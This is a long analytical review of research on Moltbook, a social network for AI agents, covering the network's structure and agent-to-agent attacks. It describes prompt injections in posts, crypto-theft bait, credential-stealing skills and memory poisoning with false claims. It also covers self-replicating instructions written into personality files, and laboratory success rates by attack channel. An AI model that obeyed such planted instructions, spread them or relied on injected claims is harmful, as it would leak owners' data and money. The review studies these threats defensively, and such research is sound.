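| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts | over 3,000 (about 1%) | malicious posts, including scams |
| Simula | 19,802 posts | 506 (2.6%) | posts with instructions aimed at agents |
| *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* | 137,014 items | about 10% | items classed as injection attempts |
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | 7,173 (18.4%) | posts with at least one "action" word |

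Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, got the last figure, 18.4 per cent, by searching posts for words that might prompt a reader to act. Their list includes "do", "use", "run" and "should", and one match was enough, so a post advising agents to use shorter file names would count even though it is not an attack. The figure is surprisingly low for such common words, so the search may have been stricter than the paper describes.

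*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* calls its figure of 10 per cent the first baseline for injection between AIs outside a laboratory. That is about four times Simula's figure, so neither rate is established.

Simula's 506 posts include a lot of repetition. One account, thehackerman, published 60 posts with hidden instructions for agents to upvote the post and follow another account, and 59 of them were duplicates. Riegler and Gautam don't explain how they identified the other injections, so it's hard to say how many were as clear as these.

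The report also singles out an account named after Adolf Hitler, which told agents that their hesitation was only "trained compliance" and gave them a command for following the account. According to the report, this account posted 17 of the 28 comments containing commands (61 per cent) and 18 of the 21 manipulative ones (86 per cent). The researchers had collected only about one in 80 of the comments on the site, so the account's real share could be quite different.

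The report concludes that manipulation between AIs is "both effective and scalable", but it didn't measure whether any agent obeyed. It also describes the 1.5 million registered agents as a possible "dormant botnet" that prompt injection could activate. This seems wrong for most of them, because a post can't activate an account that someone registered with a script and never connected to a running agent.

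Riegler later said the worst accounts had been told to behave as they did. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, he rules out the possibility that the agents "came up with" this on their own. The 59 duplicates fit that explanation, since an agent writing freely would probably vary its wording. But the researchers could see only the posts, not the owners' instructions.

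### The attacks and the agents that warned about them

Zenity Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, describes one attempted theft in *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild*. An agent posted that its owner abused it and that it was publishing the owner's wallet key in revenge. The story seems to have been bait to make other agents look at the account's posts. Some of those posts contained instructions for building a tool that would transfer crypto without asking for confirmation. Zenity Labs could not verify whether any agent lost money.

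Permiso Security, another security company, sent its own agent, Rufio, to Moltbook to hunt for threats. Rufio posted warnings, which soon drew attacks. An account called samaltman replied with instructions meant to make Rufio delete its own account. Other accounts spread text that urged agents to abandon their safety training, and two that tried to get money from agents shared a crypto wallet. Permiso reported new injection attempts every few hours but didn't publish how many agents obeyed them. Rufio spotted these attacks, but it had instructions to look for threats, and an agent that had come to chat would be less likely to notice them.

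Some agents without an obvious security job also noticed manipulative posts. Under the crypto post, Zenity Labs found comments in which agents analysed the attack and told others not to process the text. Under another post, written as if it were already popular, agents explained that this was a trick to collect upvotes. Agents could also report attacks to a shared feed, MoltThreats.

Manik and Wang tried to measure such warnings by using keywords to sort 5,712 comments. They found that posts with action words drew a higher proportion of warnings than other posts, and slightly less approval. They interpret this as agents regulating one another without human oversight.

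The result could reflect the topic of the posts rather than agents cautioning one another. A comment counted as a warning if it contained words such as "unsafe" or "risky". A post about how to secure an agent would contain plenty of action words, and a friendly reply to it would probably mention risk. Manik and Wang call the difference significant, but their text gives neither the percentages nor a statistical test. They also acknowledge that they don't know whether any agent carried out an instruction.

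Some laboratory evidence suggests that a warning can help. In one experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues paired an agent carrying a self-spreading instruction with one whose personality file contained a warning about such instructions. The second agent refused, and in many cases it persuaded the first to remove the instruction from its own file. On Moltbook, a warning in the comments would reach only agents that opened the comments before acting on the post.

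### Malicious skills

An attacker who gets an agent to install a skill no longer has to rely on a forum post, because a skill can contain code that runs with the agent's access to the owner's computer. The language model may never read the harmful code.

One of Rufio's first finds on ClawHub, the skill marketplace, was a weather app that gave the weather but also sent the user's credentials to an outside server. Permiso Security traced three other skills to a second group. A fake tool for the crypto exchange Bybit had 225 downloads, a fake trading bot for the betting site Polymarket had 152, and the third had no download figure. Researchers and automated scanners also download skills, so the 377 downloads may represent far fewer infected computers.

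Some of these attacks targeted people more than agents. Fortune (2026) reported that 14 fake skills posing as crypto trading tools appeared on ClawHub within days. One reached the front page and asked users to paste a command that downloaded harmful scripts. An owner who did so would have infected the computer even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

Attackers could use agent networks to advertise malicious skills. SecurityWeek describes a campaign called Bob P2P, in which an attacker created a convincing AI persona, placed it on social networks for agents and published a harmless skill under its name. Once the persona had earned some trust, the attacker published a malicious skill. Checking only a publisher's reputation does not protect an agent against this kind of attack.

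### Secrets that agents posted

Agents sometimes posted secrets in public. Brach and colleagues searched the posts and comments from Moltbook's first twelve days and found 140 strings that looked like passwords, 48 that looked like API keys and seven that looked like wallet seed phrases. That is about one for every 14,000 pieces of text they checked.

The true number could be higher or lower. The search for API keys covered only keys in OpenAI's format, so it would have missed many others. The password search flagged text that followed the word "password", which could include examples from tutorials. Some secrets may also have been fake, as the wallet key in the revenge post may have been. Brach and colleagues didn't test whether any of them worked.

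They also found 2,176 email addresses and 3,240 apparent phone numbers. The largest group was 7,203 crypto addresses, which are mostly harmless because people publish them to receive payments.

These figures do not link the leaks to prompt injection. An agent could publish a key by pasting its settings into a request for help or by describing its work in too much detail. The open database exposed far more keys than all of these posts combined, without any mistake by an agent.

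### How many agents followed a link

The best field test comes from Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. The researchers tested whether posts alone could make agents on the live site act. Their posts asked for a harmless action, visiting a web page that recorded where each request came from.

Their first attempt was a handwritten post resembling a prompt injection. It drew five upvotes, a few comments and the first visits. When they posted it again, Moltbook suspended the account for 24 hours for posting duplicate content. A reworded version got no votes or comments.

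To find out what worked, they copied Moltbook's list of new posts to their own server, replaced one post with a test version and let their own agents read it. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus models, mostly ignored simple injections and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. They responded better to stories, open questions and posts about agent settings. These agents were more selective than Gautam suggested when saying that agents are very naive and "do what they are told".

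The researchers then created several accounts and automated varied posts about a network for coordinating agents, each of which included the link naturally in the text. They also upvoted their own posts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from the researchers' accounts. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries.

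Zenity Labs counts each address as an agent. That is only an approximation, because several agents can share an address and one agent on a laptop can use several. Moltbook is also public, so some visits may have come from humans or from programs that collect web pages. The researchers say they recorded only agents, but they don't explain how they distinguished agents from other visitors. They report over 1,000 agents in their summary but only "hundreds" in their conclusion.

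We also don't know how many agents read the posts and ignored the link, so we can't calculate from the test what share obeyed. Opening a link in an interesting post is normal behaviour for an agent with a browser, so the visits don't show that the same agents would have sent money or deleted files, especially as the laboratory agents mostly ignored blunt injections. The visits still matter for security, because a page on an attacker's server can hold text of any length and Moltbook can't remove it.

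### How well OpenClaw resists

Laboratory tests can measure whether agents obey instructions because the researchers know what every agent has read. Zhao and colleagues set up OpenClaw on a rented server with working email, chat and a crypto wallet containing a small sum, and tried 169 attacks on each of five models. The goals included forwarding private email, switching off the firewall and sending crypto to the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the requested action.

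| Where the agent met the attack | Attacks per model | Success rates across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% for all five |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% to 100% |
| Documents on the computer | 50 | 0% to 50% |
| Email | 50 | 2% to 20% |
| Public web page | 50 | 0% to 20% |
| All attacks | 169 | 10.7% to 29.6% |

Overall, attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.6 and most often against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these rates depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats, where OpenClaw had labelled the attacker's message as the user's. Without the group chats, the success rate would be about 2 per cent against Claude Opus 4.6 and about 23 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

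None of the attacks used a social network. A Moltbook post is probably most like the public web page, since the agent fetches both with a tool. Four of the five models resisted every attack from the web page. That is encouraging, but the researchers ran fixed attacks, whereas a determined attacker would keep changing the text until something worked. Newer models have also replaced those tested.

Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for suspicious text and a second program that checked each action before the agent could take it. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this defence stopped every attack and interrupted only nine of 899 actions during ordinary work. They had designed its rules with these attacks in mind, so it may do worse against others.

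A post can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook and filled it with false claims about software security, finance and academic references. Agents that read these claims on a heartbeat visit repeated or relied on them in up to 61 per cent of cases. When the agents saved their notes, the false claims entered long-term memory in up to 91 per cent of cases and influenced answers in a later session in up to 76 per cent. These are the highest rates from any condition, and typical rates were presumably lower.

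The strongest influence was apparent agreement among other agents. Moltbook is particularly vulnerable to this because one person can run many accounts and fake votes are easy to produce. Once a claim is in an agent's notes, the agent may present it to its owner as something it knows, without mentioning the forum. A filter that looks for commands would miss a post that only makes a claim.

### When an instruction would spread by itself

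An instruction keeps spreading only if each post that carries it leads to more than one new post on average. This average is the number of agents that read a post, multiplied by the share of them that obey and the number of times each obedient agent reposts the instruction.

Suppose a post has 50 readers, 2 per cent obey it and each of those reposts it once. Each post then leads to an average of 50 × 0.02 × 1 = 1 new post. If 3 per cent obey, each post leads to 1.5 new ones, and the tenth round has about 58 posts for every one at the start. If only 1 per cent obey, the number halves each round, and a thousand posts shrink to about one after ten rounds. At 2 per cent, the average number of posts stays the same, but eventually a round will by chance have no reposts and the chain will end.

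Nobody has measured all three quantities on Moltbook. Nobody has published a figure for readers per post either, but Zenity Labs' observations allow a rough estimate. A new post stayed visible in the feed for about five to ten minutes, and the standard heartbeat was 30 minutes. Between a sixth and a third of the agents that check the newest posts would therefore see it, so reaching 50 readers would take 150 to 300 such agents. The crypto spam may have protected agents by pushing attacks out of view, because at its height a post left the first page in under a minute, and reaching 50 readers would have taken more than 1,500 such agents.

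The share of agents that obey such instructions has been measured only in laboratories, where it ranged from zero to 100 per cent depending on the model and how the instruction reached it. Zenity Labs reported the number of visits in its live test, but not the number of readers. Its researchers noticed other agents publishing variations of their posts and give three examples, but they don't say how many there were or whether the copies kept the original link.

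An agent that saves the instruction in its personality file might repost it every time it wakes, so the number of reposts per agent could be well above one. With five reposts per agent and 50 readers per post, the instruction could keep spreading if 0.4 per cent of readers obeyed. But many later readers would already have seen it, which would slow the spread.

Upvotes can also bring an instruction to more readers without any reposts. Posts by thehackerman contained hidden requests for upvotes, so every agent that obeyed would have pushed the same post higher. Some posts stayed at the top of Moltbook's "Hot" feed for more than 17 days, and agents fetched them again at each heartbeat. Zenity Labs estimated that a new post needed about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to get there. Hardly any post could get that many real votes so quickly, but an attacker able to fake votes might.

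### Laboratory spread and the record on Moltbook

In the earliest laboratory demonstrations, software did much of the copying. Papadopoulos and colleagues explain that some of these systems stored incoming messages in a shared memory and inserted them word for word into later prompts. Other researchers found strings of text that made a model repeat them but also made it useless for anything else. Papadopoulos and colleagues wanted to know whether agents would pass on an instruction because another agent had persuaded them.

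Researchers had a language model write and rewrite instructions over many rounds, keeping the versions that spread best. One agent started with the instruction in its personality file and had a short chat with a new agent. Both then lost their memory of the chat but kept their files, and any agent that had picked up the instruction went on to meet others. The instructions included advertising a crypto coin, deleting files and running a script from an unknown source.

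The best versions of the instruction kept spreading from agent to agent. Most infected agents had copied it into their personality file, and these passed it on in 55 per cent of meetings. The rest had saved it elsewhere and passed it on in only 17 per cent, mostly because they never mentioned it after waking. The overall rate was about 50 per cent, so the instruction would spread if each infected agent met more than two others.

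But these agents had little else to do, and the results varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the instruction even when it was in its own personality file, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving agents a coding task reduced the spread because they forgot to pass the instruction on. A short warning in the personality file stopped the spread almost completely.

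The researchers then repeated the experiment on a local copy of Moltbook, and the instructions failed to spread. Agents trusted a post on a social network less than a direct message, and unrelated posts competed for their attention. Even when the first agent obeyed, its reposts weakened the instructions too much to convince the next one. The successful instructions in the chat experiment had avoided this by requiring an exact copy. On the real Moltbook, an exact copy could also break the rule against duplicates, although the many identical minting posts suggest that the site enforced it unevenly.

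Only a hybrid attack spread moderately well on the copy, and only with Gemini 3 Flash. It persuaded the agent to run an installation script, which overwrote the personality file with the instruction. After that, the attack no longer depended on how well the agent had summarised a post.

The closest known case on the real site is Crustafarianism's installation command, which also overwrote the personality file. But very few agents other than the church's main promoter passed it on.

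Papadopoulos and colleagues found several other attempts in Moltbook's posts up to 18 March, but none that spread very successfully. Their search would have missed an instruction that travelled through private messages or changed agents' files without making them post. Their result still makes a large public outbreak in those first seven weeks unlikely, because an instruction that spread by reposting would have left copies in the feed.

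## Whether the agents influenced one another

Overall, activity on Moltbook looks much like activity on a human forum. A few posts attract most of the comments, and interest in a post usually fades within hours. It is hard to find agents that kept in contact with each other, and harder still to find any that changed because of what others wrote.

Crowd patterns, ties between particular agents, and lasting change from contact with other agents are separate, and a population can easily have crowd patterns without the other two. Researchers have treated all three as evidence for or against an agent "society".

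### Crowd patterns

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia compared eight months of Moltbook data with earlier measurements of Reddit and Twitter. They first removed 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded with comments. These made up 0.8 per cent of posts but held about half of the stored comments.

In the remaining data, the number of comments per post has a heavy tail: very large discussions are rare, but much more common than a bell curve would predict. Among posts with at least 100 comments, the number of posts with n comments is roughly proportional to 1/n^2.22. This means that for every 100 posts that reach a given number of comments in this range, about 43 reach twice that number. With Reddit's exponents of 1.7 to 1.9, between 54 and 62 would, so giant discussions are somewhat rarer on Moltbook.

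They also measured how fast a post's comment count grows relative to the comments it already has. This rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, as on Twitter. By the fitted curve, a ten-hour-old post grows at about a seventeenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Among roughly 740,000 posts that they followed for three days, the average post had 98.3 per cent of its comments by the end of its first day.

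None of this requires agents to influence one another for longer than a single visit. New posts push older ones out of view, so comments on them stop. A ranked feed shows popular posts to more agents, which makes those posts even more popular.

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied a more extreme case. In June 2026, thousands of agents found a small public wiki they could edit and used it to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. Even so, simple models in which agents copy whatever they can see reproduced most of the population's structure, including the heavy-tailed distribution of agents per page.

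De Marzo, Marin and Garcia think Moltbook's patterns come from agents following majorities and preferring popular content. That could be right, but the totals would be the same whether agents picked popular posts from a varied list or were shown only popular posts.

### Who got the votes

Upvotes were far more concentrated than posts. *Let There Be Claws* measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every account has the same amount and 1 if a single account has everything. Over the first twelve days, it was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes. The coefficient would also be 0.992 if eight in every 1,000 accounts shared all the upvotes equally.

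The study also found that early accounts received a disproportionate share of attention. It suggests that models learned from their training data to defer to popular accounts, and that public vote counts and trending feeds then reinforced the early accounts' advantage. Fake votes are another possible explanation. Early accounts also had more time to collect votes and posted when attention was highest.

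De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that upvotes rise more slowly with comments on Moltbook than on Reddit, a difference that seems harder to explain away. A discussion with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit but about six times as many on Moltbook, where upvotes grow with the number of comments raised to the power 0.79.

The researchers tested four explanations for the pattern and rejected all of them. Hidden downvotes in large discussions can't explain it, because downvotes make up only 0.31 per cent of votes. The author's standing doesn't explain it either, since the pattern appears among authors with low, middling and high karma. Upvotes arrive slightly earlier than comments, but the pattern remains in comparisons of posts of the same age. The researchers also rejected the idea that arguments attract replies at the expense of upvotes, because discussions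 with more disagreement did not get fewer upvotes.

Repeat commenting was not among the four. An agent can comment many times under a post but should be able to upvote it only once, so a long thread among a few agents would have few upvotes for its length. The spam filter would still let through threads whose participants averaged up to five comments each. On Reddit, people who never comment probably supply many of the votes, which would hide this effect.

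### How many comments agents returned

If two agents have a tie, they should comment on each other's posts. Ning Li drew a link from one agent to another whenever the first had commented on one of the second's posts. The network had 68,207 links, and 371 pairs of agents had commented on each other's posts. Each of these pairs accounts for two links, so reciprocity, the share of links that were returned, is 2 × 371 / 68,207 = 1.09 per cent. Li says 20 to 30 per cent is typical of human networks.

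The figure of 1.09 per cent is probably too low, because Ning Li had only 11.6 per cent of the comments from those fourteen days, and many of them lacked an author name. A pair counts as mutual only if the data include a comment in each direction, so if a crawl misses half of the links at random, the measured reciprocity halves. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) counted 153,726 links for 4 February alone, more than twice as many as in Ning Li's entire network, although their count included replies to comments.

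Larger datasets give higher figures. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined ten public datasets from the site's first month and found a reciprocity of 2.9 per cent. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found a much higher figure for the first three and a half days.

| Source | Period | Comments collected | What counts as a link | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
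| Holtz | 27 to 31 January | 115,031 | any reply to a post or comment | 19.7% |
| Li | 27 January to 10 February | 447,043 | comments on posts | 1.09% |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 3.16 million | comments between two agents | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 6.7 million | interactions between two agents | 3.3% |

Most of the gap between Holtz and the others probably comes from how they define returned contact. If an agent answers a comment under its own post, Holtz counts that as returning the contact, while Li does not. Holtz's totals work out to 6,899 mutual pairs, and about 7,500 comments had received a reply, so such answers could account for most of the pairs. Counting pairs rather than links also changes the result, and would make Li's figure 371 out of 67,836, or 0.55 per cent.

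Human comparison figures have the same problem. Zerhoudi and colleagues give a range of 22 to 60 per cent, but the 22 per cent is the share of Twitter follows that were mutual, and following someone back takes one click. It is better to measure both kinds of site in the same way. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) reports that Williams and Ferdinand compared Moltbook with Reddit and Bluesky and found far lower reciprocity on Moltbook.

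The same researchers found that within a day, chains of comments linked nearly all active agents to one another. Holtz found that two agents were, on average, fewer than three steps apart. A few accounts that comment on thousands of posts are enough to connect everybody in this way, so these links don't show that the agents formed a close community. The median agent in Holtz's data had received replies from six others and had replied to only one.

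Li also looked at how pairs of agents first came into contact. In 85.9 per cent of cases, one agent commented on a post that had fewer than ten upvotes. In 0.8 per cent, one agent mentioned the other by name. Li concludes that agents respond to whatever the feed shows them and don't seek out partners. The categories depend on vote counts, so they show which posts agents chose but not how they found them. Still, agents looking for particular others would probably have mentioned them more often.

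*MoltGraph* (2026) found a small group of agents that kept returning to the same targets across several submolts. It also argues that comments trigger activity by others. In one submolt, crab-rave, 97.32 per cent of the comments by each of three accounts were followed by a comment from another agent. But on a busy post, another comment would arrive anyway. The identical percentages also suggest that the three accounts were commenting on the same posts, in which case the figure reflects how active those posts were more than any effect of the comments.

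### Threads that grew wider but not deeper

Holtz found that 94.6 per cent of posts received a comment, but 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply. The average comment had a depth of 1.07, where 1 is a direct reply to the post and 2 is a reply to that reply. Reddit threads commonly reach a depth of ten or more when a conversation develops.

Later studies found much the same. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 85.6 per cent of conversations had no replies to comments. A program that classifies arguments also found no support, attack or other argumentative connection between the comment and the post in 64.6 per cent of cases. This doesn't mean that all those comments were off topic, because a greeting or a joke isn't an argument.

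Larger discussions had more back-and-forth. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that only 13.2 per cent of discussions with at least 25 comments were completely flat, with no replies to other comments. The deepest reply was typically at level three, however, and a discussion with ten times as many comments was only about 1.3 times as deep. Agents sometimes answered one another, but popular posts mostly drew more direct replies rather than longer conversations.

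### Comparison with early Reddit

Di Ciocco and colleagues compared Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, starting when Reddit first let users create their own communities. That period is a fairer comparison than today's Reddit, which has had two decades to develop.

The researchers sorted groups of three users on Moltbook and Reddit into the 13 possible patterns of who had commented on whom. The pattern in which one user comments on two others and gets no reply was much more common on Moltbook. Most of the other patterns, including those in which two users commented on each other, were more common on Reddit.

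Accounts that post but never comment can't return the comments they receive, but they were about as common on Reddit as on Moltbook. By Di Ciocco and colleagues' counts, 23 per cent of accounts that posted on Moltbook also commented, compared with 25 per cent on Reddit. The two sites differ much more in how active the commenters were. Moltbook's 45,507 commenters wrote about 390 comments each, while Reddit's wrote about 62. A commenter that reaches hundreds of authors will get few comments back if three-quarters of those authors never comment.

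The researchers also checked whether communities kept to their subject. They converted each community's name and up to 200 of its post titles into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured the distance between the name and the average of the titles. A larger distance means a weaker match. The mean distance was 0.552 on Moltbook and 0.461 on Reddit. Over the six months, the match weakened on Moltbook and stayed about the same on Reddit.

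Joke names such as m/blesstheirhearts may explain part of the difference, but they don't explain why it grew. Another result suggests that agents rarely chose communities by interest. Di Ciocco and colleagues grouped communities that shared many commenters. On Reddit, the communities in each group covered related subjects, with an average similarity of 0.609, compared with 0.344 for random groupings. On Moltbook the average was 0.426, not far above the 0.347 for random groupings.

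Zerhoudi and colleagues found an even weaker match between agents and communities. In their analysis, 97.9 per cent of agents never posted in a community that fitted their profile. But most posts went to the catch-all community "general", and an agent could often write about its interests there and still be counted in that 97.9 per cent.

### Leaders and groups

Li, Li and Zhou looked for agents that became well known and stayed that way, as some members of human communities usually do. They ranked agents each day with PageRank, which gives a high score to agents that attract comments from other high-scoring agents, and found that the top agents changed from day to day. But the data cover only the site's first twelve days, when its population was growing quickly and an outage disconnected every agent, so lasting leaders had little time to emerge.

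They also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Thirty got no comments, and only one got recommendations of real accounts or posts. They take this to suggest that the agents had no shared memory of which accounts were influential. The lack of comments is weak evidence, because many ordinary posts also got none. The invented recommendations are stronger evidence, since an agent that had kept notes on other accounts could have named a real one.

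*Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) treated agents that wrote in the same thread within an hour as a group and scored each group by how similar its members were in overall activity. A group scores 1 if its members had all joined the same number of threads, and lower if it combines one very busy account with occasional visitors. Groups on Moltbook averaged 0.413, compared with 0.524 on Reddit and 0.691 among people talking face to face at a conference.

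Lu and colleagues conclude that Moltbook's group discussions are broadcasts from a few hubs to an audience. The score can't establish this, because it depends on how many threads each member joined, not on who answered whom. For example, a group would score low even if its one busy agent held a long conversation with four newcomers. The score does show that a few very active accounts appear in a large share of the threads, which agrees with the comment counts.

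The study also claims more broadly that the structure of interactions limits what a group of agents can do, whatever model they run on. To test this, the researchers put agents running on 22 models into pairs, small groups and star-shaped arrangements to discuss a proposed rule for technical debates. The group score was nearly the same for every model, but the researchers had assigned the agents to their groups, so no model could have changed the score. In pairs, every model scored zero because the measure applies only to groups of three or more.

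Under identical conditions, the share of agents that ended up supporting the rule ranged from almost none with one model to almost all with another. This suggests that whether agents persuade each other depends heavily on the model.

### Whether votes and comments changed what agents wrote

An agent could also learn from others it has no ties to. The two main studies of this seem to contradict each other. Li, Li and Zhou report that agents ignore feedback and conversation partners, while Feng and colleagues report that agents respond strongly to votes.

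Li, Li and Zhou used 290,251 posts made up to 8 February. To test the effect of votes, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the high-scoring posts and further from the low-scoring ones. To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the scores among the first ten posts and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results were almost the same, and both centred on zero.

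They tested the effect of conversation in a similar way. When an agent commented on a post, they compared the 20 posts the agent wrote before the comment with the 20 it wrote afterward. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were. The result was about the same for posts the agent had not commented on, chosen at random from the same day.

These tests have sensible baselines, but they would miss small or brief effects. Suppose commenting on a post about gardening leads an agent to write one gardening post, which raises that post's similarity by 0.4. Averaged over 20 posts, the increase is 0.02. The tests also leave out most agents. The average author in the data had written about seven posts, but the conversation test requires 40, so it mainly covers very prolific accounts, some of which were probably scripts.

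For each of about 45,000 agents, Feng and colleagues found the post with the most upvotes and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. They interpret a share above half as a sign that the upvotes made the agent post more. The share was about 60 per cent among agents with high karma and about 35 per cent among those with less.

They did not compare this with what would happen by chance. If an agent has written n posts and each is equally likely to be the most popular, then on average (n − 1)/2n of its posts come after the most popular one. That is 33 per cent for an agent with three posts and 49 per cent for one with 50. Agents with more karma have usually posted more, so their share would be higher even if votes had no effect.

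Falling attention can produce a figure of 60 per cent, which chance alone can't. Comments per post dropped steeply during February, and upvotes probably did too. An agent that posted at a constant rate would then tend to have its greatest success early, before it had made most of its posts.

Feng and colleagues also found that agents moved away from their own profile descriptions after their most successful post. Among 9,214 agents, the average similarity between posts and profile fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and it fell for 71 per cent of them. Again, the researchers made no comparison with a randomly chosen post. An agent's early posts often introduce it to the site, so they resemble its profile. Many accounts also began minting tokens in February, and minting code does not resemble a profile. In a separate calculation that ignored votes, the researchers found that similarity to the profile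 fell during an agent's first week.

Both sets of results can therefore be true. An agent could post more often after a success without changing its subject, or drift away from its profile without moving towards whatever got votes. Only the interpretations conflict. Li, Li and Zhou have the better evidence on whether votes changed what agents wrote, because they compared their result with chance. Nobody has yet shown that votes had a lasting effect on agents' writing.

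All of these tests measure only what agents published on the forum. They would not detect whether an agent learned a useful trick from m/todayilearned and later used it to help its owner.

### Whether communities developed norms

Feng and colleagues also argue that submolts developed norms of their own. They sorted the posts in 189 larger submolts into clusters of similar texts and used a language model to judge whether the most typical posts in each cluster followed a clear convention. The model classified 406 of the 861 clusters as following one, and 130 submolts had at least one such cluster.

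To check the model's accuracy, the researchers used minting posts, which a simple search can identify with certainty. The clusters that the model described as minting consisted almost entirely of these posts. This shows that the model can recognise a fixed line of code, but not that it can recognise a social norm.

A pattern can recur without being a norm. One person with a template and many accounts can produce it, and so can unconnected agents that run on the same model and read the same submolt description. Newcomers who started out differently and then adapted would be better evidence of a norm. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* found little sign of that.

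Complaints about spam are more convincing evidence of influence. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts in submolts unrelated to crypto that discussed the minting wave, 305 of them complaints. One agent protested that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Some complaints came from submolts that the spam had never reached.

Agents objected to behavior that spoiled the forum, as they did to some risky posts. But the models were trained on millions of complaints about spam on Reddit, so the agents could have picked up this attitude from training rather than from one another. There is also no sign that the complaints worked, and they would not have affected a script that posts the same line on a timer.

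Tone did carry over within a thread. When a post was hostile towards another agent, 13.7 per cent of the comments under it were also hostile, compared with 3.6 per cent under other posts. An agent that matches the tone of a post is being influenced by it, at least for that one comment. But some subjects provoke hostility from everyone, and *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) warns that reply links show association, not causation.

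### The claim that human influence halves within a reply

Ning Li estimated how quickly a post's influence fades in a conversation. Li estimates a half-life of 0.58 reply levels for human-prompted posts and 0.72 for posts by autonomous agents, which means both lose more than half their influence by the first reply.

These half-lives come from the word counts described earlier, for 267 threads sorted by the first agent's timing. The fitted curve doesn't even match the averages that Li reports:

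| Thread started by | Opening post | First reply level | Second reply level | First reply level implied by the half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with irregular timing | 119 words | 65 words | 16 words | 36 to 47 words |
| Agent with regular timing | 67 words | 68 words | 38 words | 26 to 49 words |

The last column gives a range because Li's curve can level off above zero. The lower figure assumes that the length falls to zero, and the higher one assumes that it levels off at the length of second-level replies. In both kinds of thread, the first replies were longer than either figure. In threads started by regular agents, they were at least as long as the opening post.

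A better fit would not help much, because word counts can't measure influence. To measure it, Li would have had to compare the meaning of replies at each level of a thread with the post that started it and with unrelated posts on the same subject. The claim that human influence quickly disappears on Moltbook therefore has no real support, and few conversations were long enough to test it.

### Why agents formed so few ties

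Agents' poor memory is the most obvious cause. An agent whose saved notes don't mention another agent has no reason to look for it again. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to their own threads, although many had no comments to answer.

The agents' instructions also matter. Moltbook's heartbeat file tells agents to answer replies first, so an agent that followed it should have gone back to its threads. Either that wording is newer than most of the data, or many accounts weren't following the file. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that general advice in the site's files had little effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist. If that is right, adding a step that tells agents to look up accounts they had talked to before might produce more ties without any change to the models.

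Many agents also weren't active long enough to form relationships with others. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that tens of thousands of accounts were active for less than two weeks, but only hundreds for three months or more. On early Reddit, users were spread fairly evenly across all lengths of stay.

The feed's design probably contributed too, because it favoured new posts by strangers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the design from that of the agents' nature, since no comparable agent network with a different design had published its data. Researchers could separate the two by running similar agents on copies of the site with different feeds or more memory.

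Many agents run on the same few models, which makes influence hard to detect. Two agents on the same model may write alike without ever interacting, so their similarity can be mistaken for influence. Contact between them may also change their writing very little, because it was already similar.

Agents can change through contact with one another under other conditions. In the laboratory experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, some agents copied another agent's instruction into their personality file and then spread it. The agents on the wiki had no memory, but their pages remained for the next agent to read and copy. On Moltbook, a useful post soon disappeared from the feed, and an agent kept only what it had written down.

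## How the agents' writing narrowed, and what it does to a model trained on it

Moltbook agents wrote about a narrower range of things than people on Reddit do, and most of the agents that stayed for a month or more narrowed further. The main evidence is *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, a University of Chicago study from September 2026. Its researchers combined three crawls of the site, which together held 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents, up to 15 June. They also interviewed and surveyed the agents' owners, whom earlier research on the site had largely left out.

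The study calls the narrowing "semantic collapse". The term often refers to the loss of rarer words and ideas when developers repeatedly train models on other models' output. Posting on Moltbook doesn't retrain a model, so an agent's writing there can narrow only because of what the agent reads, such as its own notes and the forum, or because its owner changes the set-up.

### Variety as a distance

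The researchers first turned every post and comment into an embedding, in this case a list of 3,072 numbers. We can picture each list as an arrow of length 1, with texts of similar meaning pointing in similar directions. The cosine distance between two texts u and v is

d(u, v) = 1 − u · v

where u · v is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Identical texts have a distance of 0. Two unrelated posts by different Reddit users are about 0.89 apart.

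To score an agent's variety in a given week, the researchers averaged the arrows of its n posts and comments and measured the length R of the result. If all the arrows point the same way, R is 1. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel out and R is smaller. The score is

D = 1 − (nR² − 1) / (n − 1)

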